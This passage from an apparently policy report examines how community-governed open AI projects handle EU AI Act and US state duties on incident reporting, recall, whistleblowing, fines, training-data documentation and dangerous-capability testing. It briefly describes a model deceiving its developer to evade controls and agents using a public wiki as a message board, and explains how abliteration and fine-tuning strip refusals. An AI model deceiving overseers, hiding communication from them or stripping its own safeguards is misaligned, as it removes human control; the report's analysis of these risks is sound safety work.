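- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. This also applies, although the control that fails will usually be a user's.
- A model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls. A copy on a stranger's computer isn't under the developer's controls.

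A collective also has trouble establishing when it discovered something. If one of 675 BigCode participants reads about an attack in a chat channel, it is unclear whether the 72-hour reporting period has begun. A company has the same problem with junior staff, but it can train them and tell them whom to call. A project could publish one reporting address, put two or three people in charge of it and tell members to forward anything serious. That wouldn't bind a regulator, but it would make a late report easier to defend.

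Open developers can learn about problems with their models from sources other than logs. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, incident forms, bug bounties, and watching public forums and software repositories. A volunteer community may do all of these better than a company. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents directly.

This reply works for accidents that someone is willing to describe, but not for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who runs a model privately has no reason to post about it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which favours openness where the risks are manageable, argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody is able to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. That seems right for a model capable of serious harm, and a reporting deadline does not give anyone that ability.

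Even when a company has logs, questions about an incident can remain open. OpenAI confirmed publicly on September 5, 2026 that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and it filed an incident report with the Commission. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, and that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. The developer of an open model could not answer either of those questions.

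### Recall after download

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike the duties in Article 55, this power isn't expressly limited to models with systemic risk, so in principle it extends to a model like BLOOM. In September 2026, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls as an option for "extreme cases".

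Whoever has the password to the project's Hugging Face Hub account can withdraw a model within minutes by deleting its files, but the project cannot recall the model if that means getting back copies that people have already downloaded.

The Act may require only an attempt at recall. It defines recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models, as a measure "aiming to" achieve their return or disable them, and has no separate definition for models. If the same meaning applies to models, a project would comply by deleting the weights, asking the Hub to remove copies and altered versions, and warning the users it can reach. According to Cornelißen, a structured dialogue normally comes before an order under Article 93, and the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A project could offer the deletion, removal requests and warnings as its commitments.

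This would protect the project from a fine but wouldn't protect the public much, because responsible users would stop using the model while those who wanted it for something harmful would keep it. The only effective time to intervene with a dangerous open model is before release. California and New York have no recall duty.

### When the project no longer exists

Under the code, providers assess systemic risk continuously over a model's whole life, taking into account other software that people may combine with it. An old model's weights don't change, but a tool that appears three years later may let them do something new. A company can shut down an ageing model and have little left to assess, but an open project can't do this because copies of its model go on running.

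A disbanded project cannot carry out this duty, but a successor can. The founding agreement could transfer the records, the reporting address and the Hub account to a university or foundation when the project ends, along with some money for the work. This is easy to arrange while the members are still in contact. Charles University is a natural successor for OpenEuroLLM, while BigScience never arranged one.

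BLOOM is far too small to be presumed to carry systemic risk, so nobody has to assess its risks under Article 55. But if the Act covers BLOOM, its provider must meet the basic duties by August 2, 2027, the deadline that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives for older models. Those duties probably include preparing the documents that the open-source exemption would have waived.

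Someone who knew the data could perhaps turn BigScience's papers into the required documents in a few weeks, and would then have to answer occasional questions from the AI Office. BigScience has no staff to do this work, and neither the volunteers nor the institutions that supplied the computer are responsible for the model.

That leaves Hugging Face, which would probably do the work if the Commission asked. But the Commission's form for the training-data summary must name the provider, and by entering its own name Hugging Face would accept responsibility for a model it can plausibly deny having provided. Its lawyers might prefer to publish the documents in BigScience's name, or to delete BLOOM before the deadline. Deletion would be the cheapest option but the worst for researchers, because the copies that survived elsewhere would probably lack the documentation that makes BLOOM useful to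 study.

Most other old models are easier cases. Ai2 still exists and can complete the forms for its earlier OLMo models, and EleutherAI's Pythia-12B is below the threshold.

### Whistleblowers without an employer

California's ban on retaliation protects only employees who assess or manage risk. Volunteers are not employees, and a professor lent by her university is not the project's employee. The project can therefore obey the rule without protecting most of the people who might find a problem. SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk.

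European law is better suited to volunteers. The EU's whistleblower directive expressly protects volunteers, trainees and the self-employed when they report a breach they learned of in a work-related context. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A regular contributor to an evaluation group would probably qualify, but someone who only reads the project's chat server might not. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, so a contributor in Brazil or India may have difficulty using it.

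The code's chairs considered the existing legal protections too limited and called for a dedicated channel to the AI Office that allows anonymous communication. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that the tool is meant for people who work with AI providers, which seems broad enough to include a volunteer.

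Volunteers also need protection from retaliation somewhat less than employees do, because they have no salary to lose and much of the evidence in an open project is already public. But they can still lose computing time, credit on a paper or a reference from a senior researcher. A project can promise in its rules, at no cost, not to retaliate in these ways, but a volunteer may find the promise hard to enforce against a group that is not a legal entity.

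### Who has signed the Code of Practice?

No well-known community-governed project has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. EleutherAI, Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenEuroLLM are not on the list, and neither is Hugging Face. The page doesn't give the signatories' legal forms, so one of the lesser-known ones could be a nonprofit. In August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories, all described as companies.

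Some signatories have ties to such projects. ServiceNow led BigCode with Hugging Face, and the German company Aleph Alpha took part in OpenGPT-X. But a company's signature covers only the models it provides itself. ServiceNow's signature would cover BigCode's StarCoder2 only if ServiceNow were that model's provider, which is uncertain.

The absence of these projects from the code's signatories doesn't show that they reject it. The safety chapter applies only to providers with a systemic-risk model, and a project that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't need most of the transparency chapter. That leaves only the copyright chapter for many of them. Someone must also have the authority to sign, and signing exposes the coordinator to questions about whether all the other members are following the code.

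### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that all recipients received general questions and that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, so he saw the process from their side.

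Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission also asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

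Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not name the recipients. No published report identifies a nonprofit or a research consortium among them, but that doesn't rule one out. She said the Commission had written to developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to firms without an existing informal dialogue with the AI Office. A volunteer project where nobody reads incoming mail would probably fit both descriptions.

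A provider that ignores a request for information receives a second one, and can be fined if it fails to answer that. It can also be penalized for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a project's data team left years ago, a volunteer who answers from memory may make mistakes, so it is safer for the project to say which records no longer exist.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026. In November, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also want the EU to verify what providers declare, such as their training compute. Projects that publish their weights, data and training logs would be easier to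 check than companies that publish none of these.

### A €15 million fine and a €5 million budget

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a research nonprofit with an annual budget of €5 million fails to publish its training-data summary, 3% comes to €150,000, so it could be fined up to €15 million, or three times its annual budget. The same €15 million cap applies to every provider with a turnover below €500 million.

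Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, limits fines on small and medium-sized enterprises to the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. By its wording, that relief applies only to fines under Article 99, so it doesn't lower the nonprofit's ceiling under Article 101. If Article 101 had the same rule, the ceiling would be €150,000, a hundredth of the present figure. Cornelißen, writing after the 2026 amendments took effect, still gives the higher of the two amounts as the ceiling for model providers.

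The actual fine should be far lower. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what fine would be proportionate. It also takes account of the provider's commitments, including those in the code. A nonprofit that published its summary late and cooperated would probably pay nothing. But the fixed sum still gives its trustees a reason to worry, which a company of the same size would not have if it faced an ordinary fine under Article 99.

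The American penalties affect fewer projects. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but do not face its civil penalty. In New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, fines for failing to report or reporting inaccurately start at $1 million for a first violation and can reach $3 million for later ones. Large developers there must also help fund the office that supervises them.

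## What have these projects done about training data, privacy and documentation?

Community-governed projects have documented their training data in detail. Some also let people find their own work in the data and withdraw it, which the AI Act doesn't require. The projects have been less thorough about removing personal data, mainly because careful methods are expensive to run on a whole web crawl. They are weakest at upkeep, since an opt-out form is useful only while somebody answers requests. Even then, removing a page's influence from a model already trained on it is hard.

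### BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a collection of 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the four working groups that organised the work: one set the rules for using and releasing data, one found and prepared the data, one dealt with privacy, and one studied the law in different countries.

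The participants also drafted an ethical charter together, committing themselves to values such as openness, reproducibility, responsibility, diversity and inclusivity. The charter was mainly a reference point for discussion, but researchers also had to commit to it before they could download the part of the corpus that BigScience released first.

Volunteers chose 62% of the text source by source. At hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, they entered 252 sources in a shared catalogue. They also proposed websites, and the team took the pages from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made dataset that also draws on Common Crawl. The team wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which relied heavily on web-crawl data, and without OSCAR the model would have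 had about a third less text than its computing budget called for. Laurençon and colleagues admit that using OSCAR was in tension with the project's values of consent and privacy.

Native speakers set the filters that removed spam, pornography and machine-generated pages from the crawled text. The share of documents removed ranged from 5% in Basque to 49% in Bengali. A small central team without a Bengali speaker would have struggled to judge whether removing half the documents was reasonable, so a large volunteer project can do this job better than a company.

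BigScience did less well on privacy. It searched the OSCAR text for patterns that look like email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, social media handles or IP addresses, and masked what it found, but pattern matching like this doesn't find names. Participants had built a better tool, muliwai, which used language models and machine translation to recognise personal details in over 100 languages. The project didn't use it on ROOTS because there was too much data, nobody could fully assess the effect on the text, and the supercomputer time had a fixed schedule. A project with a public computing grant has much less freedom to postpone a training run than a company that owns its computers.

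BigScience's documentation is detailed enough to reveal a mistake that outsiders would not otherwise know about. Laurençon and colleagues report that a bug restricted the code collected from GitHub to files under GPL licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. BigScience therefore trained on code whose authors had attached conditions to reuse.

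The French state contributed the computing time through GENCI and IDRIS. Volunteers did much of the selection, but four of the paper's five lead authors worked for Hugging Face. After the workshop ended, former participants built a search engine for the corpus. According to *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023), it lets anyone examine and comment on the sources, and researchers could still apply for access to the full data. The same paper describes the governance plan for ROOTS as only partly implemented. Someone still has to approve the applications and read the comments, but there has been no project to assign that work to since 2022.

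### BigCode's opt-out and its search for personal data

BigCode trained its StarCoder models on The Stack, a dataset of public code from GitHub. ServiceNow collected the data before the project formally began. The organisers then published a governance card, a document that records who made decisions, who paid and how the project handled consent and privacy.

Hughes and colleagues explain in the card that BigCode first kept only code under permissive licences, because people who choose these usually want others to reuse their work. They say they also excluded licences with an attribution clause, because a model can't reliably credit the people whose code it learned from. That is hard to reconcile with their own terms of use, which require people who download The Stack to honour attribution clauses where they apply. The MIT licence, one of the most common permissive licences, requires copies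 to keep the author's copyright notice.

Many programmers whose code is in BigCode's dataset had chosen their licences before code models existed, so BigCode added an opt-out. Developers can enter their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their repositories the dataset contains. They can send a request to withdraw a repository in two clicks. Once the system confirms that the request comes from the owner's account, BigCode leaves the code out of later versions.

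When BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out, and it removed the associated repositories. That is very few for a dataset covering much of GitHub. It could mean that most developers didn't mind, or equally that most had never heard of the opt-out tool. In BigCode's interviews and workshops with 50 people, nobody wanted to opt out, which points towards the first explanation. But most of the participants came through open-data events, where people are unusually friendly to reuse. Some of those who did opt out said BigCode should have asked first, or should have paid.

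The opt-out also has two technical gaps. Permissive licences let anyone copy code into another repository, and the copy stays in the dataset after the original author withdraws. Withdrawing doesn't affect models that BigCode has already trained, because nobody has a reliable way to remove particular information from the weights.

BigCode trained a model to detect personal data in code, rather than relying on pattern matching alone. It hired 1,399 online workers in 35 countries to mark names, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and access keys in 12,000 code samples. It trained the detection model on these samples, then masked whatever the model found in StarCoder's training data. Hugging Face paid the workers $39,000 in total, and Toloka, which ran the platform, waived its fees.

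The detector reached an F1 score of 90%. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall (R), the share of personal data that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall are both 90%, the detector misses one item in ten. It could get the same combined score with perfect precision and only 82% recall, but would then miss almost one in five. It still did better than pattern matching, especially for secret keys, which can give a stranger access to someone's servers. Neither simple patterns nor commercial software had met the project's needs.

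BigCode also released a tool for tracing copied code. A user pastes in code the model has written, and the tool checks it against the training data and shows the likely source of any match. The user can then follow the original licence. This partly solves the attribution problem, but only for users who check.

The organisers planned to update The Stack every three months for as long as they maintained it. If they could no longer do so, they would stop distributing it in its current form and restrict its terms of use. Few projects document such a plan in advance. But the plan wouldn't affect copies that people already have, and people had downloaded The Stack about 50,000 times by May 2023. The terms require these users to move to the newest version, although enforcing that would be very difficult.

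### Apertus and late opt-outs

The Swiss AI Initiative built Apertus after the AI Act passed, and compliance was one of its stated aims. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich led the work, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provided its Alps supercomputer. The *Apertus* paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists two people from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, among the advisers.

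A web crawl is a snapshot, and the usual practice is to respect only the opt-outs that were in force on the day of the crawl. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may therefore still have its pages from 2019 in a training set. The Apertus team applied later opt-outs to older pages in four steps:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web datasets, and took the top million English and top million non-English sites.
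2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. It checked whether the file blocked any of the well-known AI crawlers.
4. If so, it deleted that site's pages from all the crawls, which went back to 2013.

Respecting late opt-outs removed fairly little data, about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The method doesn't cover every owner, because the team treated sites with no robots.txt file as available, including sites that had gone offline, and didn't check websites outside the top two million.

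Apertus's removal of personal data was more basic than BigCode's. The team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. It skipped code and mathematics, where too many harmless strings look like personal data. Part of the code came from StarCoderData, the version of The Stack that BigCode had already cleaned with its detector, in work that Hugging Face had paid for two years earlier. StarCoderData reflects only the opt-out requests received by February 2023, so code from programmers who opted out later may well be in Apertus's training data.

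### Training a model not to recite

Filtering can't remove everything, so the Apertus team also changed how the model learns. In ordinary training, a model predicts every token in a passage, and each error affects its weights. A method called Goldfish loss ignores the error on about one token in 50, so the model never learns to predict that token from that passage. A fixed calculation on the 50 preceding tokens determines whether a token is skipped, so a passage has the same gaps every time it appears. If the finished model starts to reproduce the passage, it must predict the skipped tokens without having learned them there, and a wrong prediction tends to lead it away from the original.

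To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them up to 128 times. They then gave the finished model the beginning of each passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. Their measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts, so some overlap is normal even between unrelated passages. When the 70-billion-parameter model always chose the most likely next token, it scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. That setting makes the model repeat itself, which could lower the scores artificially, so the team repeated the test with some randomness and got 0.175 and 0.180.

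These strong results show that Apertus rarely recites its training text. The test can't establish how much of this is due to Goldfish loss, because it used unseen text as the baseline rather than a second 70-billion-parameter model trained without Goldfish loss.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which the model reproduced nearly word for word. All were from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks or spacing. Even one changed token alters the calculation that determines the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what another leaves out.

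All those works are free to use. But popular song lyrics and much-quoted news articles also exist in many slightly different copies and are often under copyright, so the method is probably weakest for some of the texts whose owners care most. Removing near-duplicates before training, as BigScience did with its crawled pages, should help.

Goldfish loss also does little for privacy, because it is meant to stop the model from repeating passages longer than about 50 tokens, and a phone number or home address is much shorter.

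### The documents published with Apertus

*Apertus* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, dates the training-data summary for the first version of the Apertus model to September 1, 2025, the day before the model's release. The developers released version 1.5, which also handles images and sound, in July 2026. The summary for that version, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is eight pages long and gives a good idea of what a publicly funded project can produce.

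The form lists the institute as provider and gives an email address. It doesn't specify whether the institute is a legal entity separate from the two universities. The space for an EU representative contains no name, although the provider is Swiss. This omission is consistent with the open-source exemption, because the licence is Apache 2.0, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026).

The institute lists its large datasets by name and links to a complete list, but some details are unclear or missing. Its policy excludes "share-alike" licences, which require users to pass on the same terms, yet the form gives the licence of one speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a share-alike licence. The team may have used only the CC-BY part, but this isn't clear from the entry. The institute also ticked the box for using web crawlers but didn't describe them. The AI Accountability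 Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) criticised this gap in August.

A more serious weakness is that version 1.5 reuses the opt-out list from January 2025, although its data runs to April 2026. A website that first blocked AI crawlers in summer 2025 isn't on the list, so its older pages may still be in the training data. The list probably covers images less well, because the team made it by ranking websites according to their text.

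The system for handling individual removal requests is unfinished. People can ask the team to remove personal data or copyrighted material, but the developers can't change copies that others have downloaded. They planned instead to publish a filter that blocks the requested details in the model's output. According to the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, users should download the latest filter every six months. In July 2026, ten months after release, there was still no filter available, according to the card. Even when one exists, it will only work for copies of the model whose users install it.

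Apertus has handled staff changes better than a one-off workshop could. According to the author list in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), at least six of the 17 people on the original core team are on the new one, and most of the new team's other members were not on the original. The newcomers could reuse the published data-preparation code. They also reused the opt-out list, which suggests that refreshing it was not clearly anyone's job.

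### Common Pile, SmolLM3 and Marin

EleutherAI avoided most of the opt-out problem by choosing text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. In June 2025, it and several partners released about eight terabytes of this text as the Common Pile. The group then trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which suggests that a small model doesn't need unlicensed text to be useful.

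The larger of these two training runs took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, just under the European Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold, so EleutherAI probably had no duty under the AI Act to document either model. The approach still depends on accurate licence labels, but people sometimes put open licences on work they don't own when they upload it. Other projects have used the collection. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, for instance, took permissively licensed code from it for Apertus.

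Hugging Face is the organisation most likely to be held responsible for BLOOM. If it ever has to publish a training-data summary for BLOOM, it already knows how to complete the Commission's form, having done so for its own model, SmolLM3. SmolLM3 came out in July 2025, just before the AI Act's duties began, so its summary wasn't due until August 2027. Hugging Face had published one by March 2026, when a Tech Policy Press article on large developers' weak disclosures named it among the early summaries that passed the assessors' review. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, notes that the company declares no user data and no commercially licensed data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also discussed the assessment with the researchers and pointed out places where the form can be read in more than one way.

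Researchers at Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, announce each experiment on GitHub before running it, and outsiders can follow the results live, including the failures. This is probably the most complete record of any project described here, because nobody can tidy it up afterwards, but it is scattered across many discussion threads and code files. A photographer or novelist who wants to know whether Marin used her work would find a short form far easier to use.

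Very open projects don't necessarily publish that form. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries, including those for Apertus, SmolLM3 and SpeakLeash's Bielik model. It lists none from Marin, EleutherAI or Ai2 and none for BLOOM or StarCoder, but its preliminary list of missing summaries doesn't include those projects either. Some of their models are too small for the rules or came out early enough that their summaries aren't due until August 2027, but Ai2's Olmo 3 is large enough and came out after the duties began. If the Act covers Olmo 3, Ai2 needs to publish a summary even though it has already published the training data.

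### Which legal duties do these practices meet?

The practices come closest to meeting the two duties that the AI Act keeps for open models, the training-data summary and the copyright policy. They are less useful for the rest:

| Duty | BigScience | BigCode | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Not in the required form, but most of the information exists | Same | Published, without crawler details |
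| Copyright policy | Partial: rules for data, but weak on consent | Mostly: licence filter and opt-out | Yes, with an ageing opt-out list |
| Erasing personal data on request | Not from the model | From the dataset, not from the model | Output filter promised, missing as of July 2026 |
| Safety testing, security and incident reports | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The European Commission says the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including rights holders, enforce their rights. For an individual, the search tools for ROOTS and The Stack do this better than the Commission's template, which doesn't list individual works, but the Act still requires the template. For BLOOM, the ROOTS paper already names the datasets, languages and crawl dates. The field on copyright opt-outs would be hard to complete, because Laurençon and colleagues considered it nearly impossible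 to ask the people behind crawled pages for consent.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), signatories adopt a copyright policy and put someone in charge of overseeing it. BigCode's card could serve as the policy document with modest editing. BigScience's charter and papers explain the project's principles well, but they can't make anyone responsible for a copyright policy today. The Swiss institute hasn't signed the code, but it publishes a policy and has staff to keep it current.

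The largest gap concerns personal data, and it arises more under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, than under the AI Act. The GDPR often lets people require an organisation to erase data about them. All three projects reduced the amount of personal data before training, which limits the harm. None of them can remove a particular person's data from a finished model, and companies can't do so reliably either. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can block a name in every answer within a day, while the developers of an open model can only publish a filter and ask people to use it.

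Work on training data doesn't help a project complete the transparency reports in California and New York, which don't cover that subject, and it doesn't meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A project could document all its training data and still not know whether its model would help someone write malware.

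## What have these projects done about dangerous capabilities and misuse?

Community-governed projects have done useful work on dangerous capabilities, mostly through research or checks before a particular release. None of the best-known projects appears to have published a safety framework. The Swiss AI Initiative comes closest, with a review that can stop a release. EleutherAI has helped show that a model can be trained without learning much hazardous biology. Ai2 trains its models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training.

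### Frameworks and rules against release

This section covers the public record of six developers as of early December 2026. Nous Research and Prime Intellect are companies, but both have trained models on outside contributors' hardware.

| Developer | Safety framework | Risk thresholds | Rule for not releasing a model | Tests for dangerous knowledge or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | None known | None known | None known | Yes, in research on hazardous biology |
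| Ai2 | None known | None known | None known | Yes, including tests by outsiders |
| Swiss AI Initiative | None known | Not public | Yes, a blocking review | Yes, including weapons and hacking |
| OpenEuroLLM | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nous Research | None known | None known | None known | A refusal test that mostly rewards compliance |
| Prime Intellect | None known | None known | None known | None known |

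A project marked "none known" may still have an internal policy or may have reported its tests somewhere obscure. OpenEuroLLM's position is unclear partly because its first official model is only days old.

The security measures in Prime Intellect's papers are meant to protect the training run from its contributors, not to protect the public from the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) covers checks on whether outside contributors ran their computations honestly, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) covers isolated environments for running code that the model writes.

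The law does not require any of the six projects to have a safety framework, because none has trained a model of its own above the relevant thresholds. Apertus is the closest. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about two trillion more tokens, bringing its total training compute to a little over 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70% of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

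Nous Research measures refusals mainly to reduce them. Its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A model scores higher for refusing less, except in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 21.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 11.3 for GPT-5.

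Refusals deter casual users who wouldn't go to the trouble of removing them from an open model, although Nous Research could fairly argue that they often block harmless questions and that a determined attacker can remove them anyway. The largest Hermes 4 model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nous used a tiny fraction of that compute, so, like Prime Intellect with INTELLECT-2, it probably has no provider's duties for the new version.

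### The review before Apertus 1.5

Every candidate for release as Apertus 1.5 went through a manual review. The project's safety and security lead then recommended for or against release. Xu and colleagues write that a single risk can block a release if it is both likely and severe.

The team tested each candidate in its normal form and again after abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

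The abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes for indiscriminate weapons. None of the recipes the team examined was complete enough for someone to build a weapon at home, and none added anything to what is on the web. The Swiss branch of the security company Orange Cyberdefense tested the models' hacking ability and found them of limited use and well behind other common open models.

The weapons test assumes a moderately skilled attacker working at home, so it leaves out biological weapons, which take special equipment to make, and nuclear weapons, whose components are hard to get. Xu and colleagues consider tests for these weapons important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. That judgment is probably right for Apertus 1.5, but it needs rechecking with each new version.

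Outsiders can't easily check the review. The team keeps its criteria private because publishing them could help malicious users, and it provides the review report only on request. Some decisions depended on comparisons with other models. In Serbian, for example, the candidates did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice, but the team went ahead because the candidates did better than other common open models.

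Comparing models in this way makes sense because blocking one achieves little if a criminal can download a more dangerous one. But if every developer reasons like this, the most permissive model on the market sets the standard for all of them. A safety framework with thresholds fixed in advance would avoid that. The project publishes a document based on the EU's Code of Practice, but it covers only transparency and copyright.

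### Why filter the training data?

The developer of an open model can't monitor or block its users, so the main safeguard left after release is the model's training to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing safeguards within several hundred steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using a small batch of text.

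Refusals are fragile because safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes only whether the model outputs it. If the model never learned something, removing its refusals can't expose it, and an attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which is harder.

*Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this idea on biology. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from papers on topics relevant to biological weapons. A text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The two-stage filter used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version removed them all.

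The team trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. The computation needed to run the filter depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it should be an even smaller share of training compute for larger models. If the classifier had to read the same share of documents, filtering Apertus-70B's original 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of that model's training compute.

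The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which they presented each option separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both of these versions.

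| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The mixed filter is strict for most of pre-training and uses the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens. Both filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but better than guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because they could still spot clues in the answers. General ability barely changed. The mixed filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it is probably noise rather than a benefit of filtering.

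O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

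The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle, because the creators of the WMDP tests and datasets spent over $200,000 on them. An amateur would struggle to pay for that much expert work, but a government or a well-funded group would not.

### Where filtering fails

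Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant abstract along with each question, the models answered well. An AI agent that can search the web could therefore look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could do the same search, so the model would add little. Their argument is fair for a single fact, but weaker for a long task in which the model also has to interpret and combine what it finds.

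Adding circuit breaking prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that doesn't require specialised knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can learn to be abusive from almost anything. Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out too, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming.

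The researchers mixed deliberately wrong versions of the biology papers into the training data, but this didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. They suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The experiment is convincing for small models, but it's less clear how well the method would work on strong ones. Even the unfiltered model knew little hazardous biology, so there was not much to remove. None of the models had learned to follow instructions, and all the tests of knowledge were multiple-choice or similar. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from what remained.

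A project that publishes all its training data has another difficulty, because a list of the removed documents would give an attacker a good starting point. O'Brien and colleagues kept their list private, but they published the filtering code and the original dataset is public, so someone could probably reconstruct much of the list. Multilingual projects would need suitable filter terms in each language. Volunteers could help with these, as they did with BigScience's other filters.

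Apertus 1.5 doesn't use this approach. Xu and colleagues measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP but don't try to reduce it, because such knowledge overlaps with general ability. WMDP accuracy rose slightly between versions 1.0 and 1.5, from 51.4% to 53.5% for the smaller model and from 54.9% to 56.7% for the larger. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer can separate hazardous knowledge from general ability, at least in biology, but only by filtering the data before pre-training, so the method can't help BLOOM or any other finished model.

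### Ai2's safety training for Olmo

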